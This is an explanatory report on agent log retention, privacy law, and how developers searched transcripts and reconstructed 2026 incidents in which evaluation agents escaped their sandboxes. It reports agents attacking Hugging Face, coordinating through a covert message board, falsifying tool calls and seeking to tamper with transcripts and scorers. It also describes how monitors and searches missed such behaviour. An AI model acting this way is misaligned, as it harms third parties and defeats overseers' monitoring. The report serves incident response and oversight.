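The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had asked it to erase. She declined to narrow the order a few days later because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan.

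The order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, and the agreement also required it to preserve logs from certain accounts.

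OpenAI then offered to search a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations and produce only those involving the publishers' work. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) reports that Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, including conversations that seemed irrelevant. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text.

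In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the plaintiffs also say the redactions hid the names of news outlets and journalists. None of these allegations is a court finding.

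An agent log could have the same problem if a privacy filter removed the names of affected parties, because an investigator would search for those names. Developers also can't assume that their deletion schedule will run as planned. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products.

### How the GDPR applies to security logs

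The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including usernames, email addresses and often IP addresses. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as a processor for its API, so its customer is normally the controller. A developer that tests its own agent decides what to log, so it is the controller.

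| Principle | Requirement | Application to an agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Use data only for stated purposes and compatible ones | Don't reuse incident logs to assess employees |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what the purpose needs | Record which customer records an agent took, without copying them |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data only as long as necessary | Give each type of record a deletion date and a reason |
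| Legitimate interests | Use data without consent if the need for it outweighs people's interests | Write down the reasoning before logging starts |
| Erasure | Delete data on request, with exceptions | Check for legal claims before deleting evidence |

European authorities accept that security logs have a legitimate purpose. The GDPR's preamble recognises processing personal data for network security as a legitimate interest, provided it is strictly necessary and proportionate. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing IP address can be personal data, but that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in storing it after a visit to keep the site working. The French regulator, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs for six months to a year, or longer if they can justify it. Its security guide gives using logs to count employees'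 working hours as an example of misuse.

The 2026 incidents suggest a minimum retention period of 12 months, which is at the top of the CNIL's normal range. A developer would need a specific reason to keep higher-risk transcripts for three years, and the time it takes to discover incidents seems a fair one.

To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must meet a three-part test: the purpose must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it. Finding out what an agent did to somebody is clearly a legitimate purpose. Keeping a full copy of stolen data is harder to justify as necessary, because the developer mainly needs to tell the owner which records the agent took. On the third part, the people in those records would not expect an AI developer to hold their data, but they benefit if the developer can warn them.

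The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for a legal claim. If an affected company asks a developer to delete data that the developer's agent took, the developer should first offer the company a copy of the evidence, because the company may not realise that it will need it for its own investigation.

### Retention terms for agents and APIs

Under a zero data retention agreement, a developer doesn't store prompts or responses after it returns the response. Customers usually need the developer's approval for such an agreement. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's guide to its API, and two Google Cloud documents, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

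| Service | Usual retention | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | Depends on the feature and agreement | With approval |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Only with special authorisation |
| Claude Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the transcript | Unavailable |
| OpenAI API, main text services | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, and often 30 days of stored responses | With approval |
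| OpenAI API, agents service | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; saved state until deleted | Unavailable |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Depends on contract and settings |
| Google Cloud, Deep Research agent | Session data for seven days | Storage can't be switched off |
| Google Cloud, Fable, Mythos and flagship OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | With the model provider's approval |

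Agent products tend to store more data than plain model calls do, because an agent needs saved state to resume its work. An investigator should therefore ask early whether the customer used one, since the transcript may still exist even if the customer has zero retention for its other requests.

Zero retention also has safety exceptions. If Anthropic's systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. Depending on the arrangement, OpenAI then keeps either encrypted logs that its staff can't normally read or flagged content that staff can read.

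The biggest change in 2026 came on 9 June, when Anthropic began requiring data to be retained for at least 30 days for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions released in November. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its risk report, as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

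OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

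In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar arrangement, in which monitoring data stays in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn and offered some customers temporary zero retention on Fable models until it was ready. Customers must now find people to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

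These schemes are better for an investigator than having no records, but they move the evidence from the developer to the customer. A customer that misused an agent would control the evidence against it, so these agreements need a preservation hold that the customer can't cancel alone. A 30-day limit is also short, given that some of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months.

### Privacy techniques and their cost to investigators

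The simplest technique is to separate metadata from content, as in the tiered retention scheme, and let more people read the metadata than the content. But metadata alone usually doesn't show what data the agent took. It can also contain secrets. For instance, some web addresses include an access token, which the harness should remove before logging the address.

Pseudonyms replace a name or account with a code, and a separate, restricted table links the two. Each person should keep the same code throughout an investigation, or the investigator can't connect their actions. A plain hash of an email address is a poor pseudonym, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for a developer that can reverse it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that it may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable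 way to identify the people, which could make it easier to share logs with outside investigators.

Redaction on entry removes secrets before the harness writes the log, so unlike the other techniques, it can't be undone. Software usually finds credentials by their format, so it misses some and removes some harmless text. A filter that catches 99% of 10,000 credentials leaves 100 in the log. One that removes every 40-character hexadecimal string will also delete many of the identifiers that the version-control software Git gives to code changes, which an investigator may need to find what an agent altered. The filter should replace each item it removes with a label, such as "access token", and a fingerprint.

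A developer can also seal the content, which means encrypting it so that two people must cooperate to read it. To do this, the developer splits the encryption key K into two shares:

```
a = random value as long as K
b = K XOR a
K = a XOR b
```

XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Neither share alone reveals anything about K. The system should log every opening, as Anthropic logs its approved reviewers' access to retained conversations.

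Sealing slows urgent investigations. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation team began reading its agent's activity within minutes of an alert. Responding that quickly would be difficult if the transcripts were sealed and the second keyholder were unavailable. Developers could leave the last few days of test transcripts unsealed, or have two keyholders on call at all times. Automated monitors can read each entry before the harness seals it.

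Erasure is awkward in a tamper-evident log, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. One solution is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted text:

```
c_i = Encrypt(K_customer, m_i)
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || c_i)
```

To erase the customer's data, the developer destroys K_customer. This makes the entries unreadable, but the chain still passes verification. If the developer had calculated the chain from the unencrypted text, someone could still confirm guesses about short entries after the key was destroyed.

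OpenAI already encrypts some business customers' data in a related way, called envelope encryption. One key encrypts the data, and a second key, held in the customer's own system, encrypts the first. OpenAI applies this to saved application state, though some products don't support it. If a customer destroys its key, OpenAI can no longer read the data.

Destroying the key works only if no copy of it survives in a backup and no readable copy of the content survives elsewhere, such as in a search index. Even then, it may not count as erasure in law. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the CNIL described making data inaccessible in this way as close to erasure, but did not treat the two as identical.

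One key per customer is also too coarse for agents. A customer's transcript may contain data from another company whose systems the customer's agent entered by mistake, and destroying the customer's key would destroy that company's evidence too. Using a separate key for each affected party's data in each run would avoid this. Preservation holds should also cover these keys.

### Matching a leaked credential without disclosing it

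Suppose an agent finds an access token that belongs to a user of an outside platform. The developer wants the platform to cancel the token, but doesn't want to keep a usable copy in its log or send one by email. It can store this fingerprint instead:

```
f = HMAC(k, credential)
```

HMAC is a standard way of computing a message authentication code from a hash function. Here k is a random secret key that the developer and the platform share. The same key and credential always give the same fingerprint, but nobody can recover the credential by reversing it. In Python, the calculation is:

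```python
import hmac, hashlib

def fingerprint(k, credential):
    return hmac.new(k, credential.encode(), hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
```

The platform computes fingerprints for its own tokens with the same key, and the two companies compare lists. With made-up values shortened to six characters, the comparison might look like this:

```
DEVELOPER'S LOG                 PLATFORM'S RECORDS
run 7f3a / 1455    e7702b       token 5512    09be47
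run 7f3a / 1460    c20d95       token 5513    c20d95   match
```

The platform can now cancel token 5513 and search its logs for it, although neither company sent the token to the other. OpenAI could have used this method to report the 14 Hugging Face credentials that its agents found. A match doesn't prove that the same intruder was responsible.

Both companies must encode the credential identically, because even an extra space changes the fingerprint. Many platforms keep only a hash of each token, so they can't compute HMAC(k, token) later. If a platform uses an ordinary SHA-256 hash, both companies can use HMAC(k, SHA-256(token)) instead.

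A plain hash would be adequate for a long random token, since nobody could try all the possibilities, but not for a weak password or a short code. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in a tenth of a second. With HMAC, an intruder who steals the log can't test guesses without k.

The developer must therefore protect k from anyone who might obtain the fingerprints. The key should never enter the sandbox, the log or the log's backups. A separate service, preferably using hardware that doesn't release its keys, can compute fingerprints for the harness and limit how many it computes. The other company is also a risk, because it holds k and could test guesses against any fingerprints it receives. The developer should use a different key for each partner and send each one only the fingerprints that concern it.

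The companies also need to avoid losing k. If they replace it every year, they must keep each old key for as long as they may need to match fingerprints made with it.

A developer can't agree on a key in advance with every company its agents might affect. It could instead seal the original credential for a few days, identify the affected company and agree on a key with it, then compute the fingerprint and delete the credential. The developer would briefly hold a working secret, but this is much safer than leaving the secret in the main log for a year.

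### Usage analysis without reading conversations

Developers can learn some things from logs without letting anyone read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described an early system for this at Anthropic in *Clio* (2024). Clio works in several steps:

1. Claude extracts a chosen feature from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar conversations.
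3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system removes groups that involve too few people or conversations, and checks the rest for private information.

Analysts then see the groups. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was hard to spot from any single conversation.

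Clio relies on several practical safeguards, without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds one in the form of differential privacy. This means introducing enough randomness that including or excluding one person's data barely changes the results. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, a method M must satisfy the following for every set of possible results S:

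```
P[M(D) in S]  ≤  e^ε · P[M(D') in S] + δ
```

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

These systems suit questions about common behaviour, such as how often agents send email, but are unsuitable for investigating a single incident. The Mythos 5 package came from one run, so a minimum group size would probably have removed it. Differential privacy is also designed to hide individual contributions. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are more useful for security because they can raise an alert about one customer's activity.

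### Customers' confidentiality and affected parties' evidence

Customers have good reasons to resist broad content logging. Companies told Anthropic that if another organisation stores their data, they have to notify their own customers and change contracts. In regulated industries, only certain employees may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so review by a developer's staff could break the rules. Privacy advocates can also point to the New York Times case, in which a court order stopped OpenAI from removing deleted conversations within 30 days, as it had promised. A developer can be sure of avoiding this only if it doesn't hold the data.

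Affected parties are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the developer and no say in its retention terms. If the developer has kept only metadata, it may be unable to tell an affected company which customers' records the agent read. The company might then have to choose between warning all its customers and warning none.

Keeping logs conflicts least with confidentiality in developers' own tests, where the 2026 incidents happened. A fictional hacking exercise shouldn't contain any customer's confidential material, so the developer has little reason to discard the transcript over customers' objections. Most of the sensitive data in it belongs to affected parties, and the developer can seal that data while contacting them.

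Logging is harder when customers run their own agents. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to keep metadata about requests that could change an outside system, while the customer keeps the content under an agreed preservation hold. But if a customer runs its own harness with zero retention and keeps poor logs, an affected party may have only its own records. The new monitoring schemes screen for signs of serious misuse, so they could easily miss an agent that accidentally opens an account on the wrong company's website.

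## Searching the logs and reconstructing an incident

Logs only help developers find an incident if somebody searches them. Anthropic had the transcripts of all four of its incidents, the oldest from January 2026, but it began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI announced one in July. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of their agents' activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued.

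### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, with 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents on 24 July and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July.

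Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. In an agentic search, an AI agent chooses its own queries and decides which files to open. This can find relevant material quickly, but it doesn't reliably show that nothing else is there, because the agent may never open some of the files and may not list the ones it skipped.

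The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling files for METR, which received employee-level access at the company in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic then scanned them and found the January incident. This late discovery is a good argument for making a full list of transcripts before the first search.

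Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as subagent logs, training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

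| Search | Transcripts | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic search in July | 141,006 | Three incidents | Runs outside the selection, and files the agent never opened |
| Scan of the missing set in August | Not published | A fourth incident | Runs that nobody had yet listed |
| Wider search, first stage | About 481 million | 9.2 million flagged | Connections whose address never appeared in the transcript |
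| Wider search, second stage | 9.2 million | The same four incidents, and no others as severe | Harm that the reviewing model explained away |

The first stage depends on what the agent happened to print, so a developer should search the egress records too.

The second stage depends on Claude's judgement, and Anthropic's tests of a separate monitor give some reason for caution. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 package run. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results. Monitors sometimes need the reasoning, though. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A careful developer would probably have its reviewing model read each suspicious transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once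 without, even though this would double the cost.

Finding the four known incidents again gives only limited reassurance that the search method works. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four also came from the same partner's tests, so a search that works on one of them is likely to work on the others.

Searches modelled on a known incident have a similar weakness. Mythos 5 constantly described its surroundings as a simulation, so an investigator might search for that word. That search would miss the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint in the January incident, which never used the idea of a simulation, although 87% of its reasoning passages treated its targets as part of the exercise. A different warning sign in that run was the model's repeated attempts to stop. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abort the task, and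 couldn't because of a fault in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. A harness can easily log each failed attempt to stop, and a simple query would find them.

METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### An inventory of runs with internet access

All four of Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, and Anthropic believed it. A developer that selected runs by their prompt or intended configuration would therefore have left out every run that mattered. Before searching, it needs an inventory based on what each sandbox could actually reach, with one row for every run:

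- the run identifier, the test and the organisation that operated the sandbox
- internet access according to the configuration
- internet access as measured, by a connection test before the run and egress records during it
- the location of the transcript and network records
- who has searched those records, when and by what method

The developer should first search the runs whose configured and measured values differ. It should also compare the number of rows with an independent count, such as the number of jobs its scheduler started or the number of runs its testing partner recorded. A search of 141,006 logged runs is incomplete if more runs took place.

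The inventory can also help investigators decide where to start. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face incident. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also joined the board more often when they had a larger reasoning budget. A developer with only a day to search should start with unsolved tasks and runs with large reasoning budgets, then work through the rest.

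### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's difficulty was different, because its staff saw several warnings at the time. Its agents had used the package mirror to reach the internet by 26 May, 46 days before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules didn't allow.

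On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the mirror. The alert the next day was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. The responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The evaluation still continued, apparently because the responders had found out who was responsible for the traffic. But knowing that a test caused an alert doesn't make the activity acceptable.

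Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the mirror made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the mirror offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

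According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time of the 5 July outage, or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other. Their own responders had identified the board on 27 June. The missing information was in the records of that earlier alert, so a better agent log would not have solved this. Alert records should be as searchable as the transcripts, with fields for the systems involved, the test, the explanation, the decision and the person who made it. Anyone investigating the outage could then have found the earlier alert by searching for the mirror's name.

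OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in training, where automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

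### Changes to monitoring and escalation

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning concentrated on internal coding agents, so research tests like ExploitGym received less attention. The company now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. As of late August 2026, its plan for handling alerts was as follows:

1. The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after it detects something concerning.
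2. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour.
3. The people paged can end the experiment themselves.
4. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step is the biggest improvement because it makes pausing the default, which it wasn't on 27 June. An hour in total should also be fast enough for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

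In August, OpenAI was still developing other parts of the plan. It was working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on tools to stop every run of a particular test across the company. It was also adding decoys that no legitimate workload would touch, and writing down which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

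Anthropic's main gap was in evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. That sample could easily have left out a single run like the one behind the Mythos 5 package.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect aggressive probing of a sandbox, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than OpenAI's approach, in which a person normally decides whether to stop. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its known incidents, but this is to be expected because they were built in response to those incidents. False alarms will also end legitimate tests, though losing an evaluation run usually does much less harm than breaking into somebody's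 database.

Anthropic also asks its testing partners to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the challenge is solvable, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. The monitor must have the scope of the exercise to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on other systems. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, and the monitor can check whether the model follows it.

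### Reconstructing an incident step by step

A developer that finds a suspicious run should stop the agent and preserve the evidence before repairing anything. On 5 July, OpenAI saved the mirror's storage before bringing a new mirror online. But the copy that Wijk and colleagues received of the message board OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines running the mirror. This is one reason the investigators couldn't rule out that messages had been altered.

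The second step is to put every record on one timeline, in UTC, with a column for the source and another for how reliable the time is. For the fictitious package upload used earlier, an excerpt could look like this:

```
TIME (UTC)     SOURCE        EVENT                                 TIME IS
09:21:07.412   action log    7f3a / 1402 requests package upload   exact
09:21:07.702   name server   sandbox 0192 looks up PyPI            exact
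09:21:07.744   flow record   10.4.0.92 connects to 203.0.113.20    exact
09:21:09       PyPI          version 0.0.2 arrives                 to the second
09:21:10.118   action log    upload program ends, status 0         exact
about 09:35    transcript    agent writes notes on the package     estimated
09:47:30.205   flow record   10.4.0.92 connects to 192.0.2.44      exact
```

The third step is to join the action and egress records. The first flow record belongs to action 1402. The second, at 09:47:30, has no matching action, so the investigator checks the operating-system record, which might show that a background program started by action 1399 made the connection. The investigator then adds the owner of 192.0.2.44 to the list of possible affected parties. Matched pairs can be set aside, which usually leaves far fewer records to examine by hand.

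The fourth step is to work backwards from each outside effect to a run. Starting from the effects ensures that each affected party gets an answer, whereas an investigator who starts from the transcripts may stop after finding one convincing explanation. For each effect, the investigator should record whether they identified the exact action, only the run, or neither, so that later summaries don't present guesses as facts. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name on the message board belonged to one consistent agent. They became confident only after they had a fuller set of transcripts and could trace almost any message to its writer.

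The last step is to estimate how much is missing from the reconstruction. Without this estimate, neither the investigator nor the affected party can tell whether the account is complete.

### Sampling for completeness

Wijk and colleagues' first transcripts covered only a small part of the incident. OpenAI had chosen about 285 of them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of these messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent.

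OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search had missed. It then searched for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's location and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This broader, simpler search worked much better, and the investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had successfully falsified some tool calls.

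They then repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to an exact action and six more to an agent, and could not trace one at all. To see how much a sample like this can establish, suppose first that it had contained no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n random samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

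```
(1 - p)^n      = 0.05
n · ln(1 - p)  = ln(0.05)  ≈  -3
p              ≈ 3/n
```

By the rule of three, if 100 samples contain no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. Reducing that limit to 1% takes 300 samples without a miss, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If there are some misses, the full binomial formula gives a higher limit.

| Misses in 100 samples | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Case |
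|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | A clean sample |
| 1 | 4.7% | Messages that Wijk and colleagues could not trace to an agent |
| 7 | 12.7% | Messages that they could not trace to an exact action |

Tracing succeeded for 99 of the 100 sampled messages, which is consistent with Wijk and colleagues' estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone rules out only shares below about 95.3%. It was drawn from ordinary messages on one board between 7 and 13 July, so it could not have included an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. An AI agent also did the tracing, so a wrong match would have counted as a success.

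Random sampling works well for measuring gaps in a set of records but badly for ruling out rare incidents. Suppose Anthropic drew 3,000 transcripts at random from the 472 million that its first scan didn't flag, and found no incidents. By the rule of three, the incident rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 472,000 transcripts, whereas Anthropic's four known incidents involved only seven runs.

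For rare incidents, a developer can instead test the search by planting altered copies of known incident transcripts among ordinary ones and counting how many it finds. If the search finds all 60 of 60 planted copies, its miss rate for cases like those is probably below 5%. Real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the developer should vary the planted copies and include some in which the agent never mentions simulations or harm.

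Investigators can also use two independent lists to estimate how many effects are missing from both. If the action log contains 40 outside effects, the egress records contain 50, and 36 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 36, or about 56. The two lists together contain 54, so about two effects are probably missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that being absent from one list doesn't make an effect more likely to be absent from the other. If an agent used a route that avoided both records, the estimate will be too low.

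### AI models as analysts

Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI incident were millions of tokens long, and the message board had about 1.2 million entries, which was too much for a small team to read unaided. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days. OpenAI supplied the credits free and eventually let the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The team ran twelve sweeps of the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. In each sweep, the model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.

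The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them by hand. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later sweep designed to find them still missed several, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

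Results also depended heavily on how the investigators worded a question. The figure of at least 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts used a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Anyone publishing such a figure should also publish the instructions given to the model.

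GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because it was one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of scope, and the investigators worried that reading those agents' messages might make it more inclined to side with them. The investigators found no specific case of it lying, but were not confident they would have detected one. A model from another developer would have been a sensible second reader, at least for the most important passages.

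Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that investigating without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Given the volume of logs, the second point is hard to dispute. The practical response is to have AI find passages, have people confirm them, and mark every statement in the final account that nobody has confirmed.

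Hosted AI models may also refuse to analyse the logs. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack in July, it submitted its logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, an exception that few victims of an attack could get at short notice.

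Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AI agents using it went through the log, worked out the order of events in the attack, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs never went to an outside provider. Hugging Face doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safety filters, but it advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

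SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends that security teams test any model in their response plan on real malicious material. The published transcript of the Mythos 5 package run would make a good test. A team can find out in an afternoon whether its model will process the transcript at all, and whether it identifies the package registry as real.

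## Legal duties to log, report and share records

No law in force clearly requires a developer to keep the logs described so far when it runs an internal hacking test. The EU, California and New York have each passed laws relevant to agent records, but these laws mostly regulate products that people use or very large-scale harms. Much of what outsiders have seen of the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosure and private agreements.

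### EU logging duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Its explicit logging duties apply to the high-risk systems. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let its provider and deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

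An agent that screens job applicants and emails them would probably fall under these rules. Its provider would have to build in logging, but Article 12 lists the required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The list has no field for an outside system or a credential.

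In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties. They would then start no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to the tests behind the 2026 incidents, which probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to fall into this category. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

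The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads a company's database might cause a breach of those laws if the database holds personal data. If an agent uploads a package that only malware scanners install, the upload probably has none of these results.

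The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

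The reports need much of what an agent log contains, including the dates, the model, the victims, the chain of events and the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. A developer could not reliably describe the chain of events without an action log. The Code doesn't specifically require network records, though a developer may need them to identify the victims.

### The dispute over the research exemption

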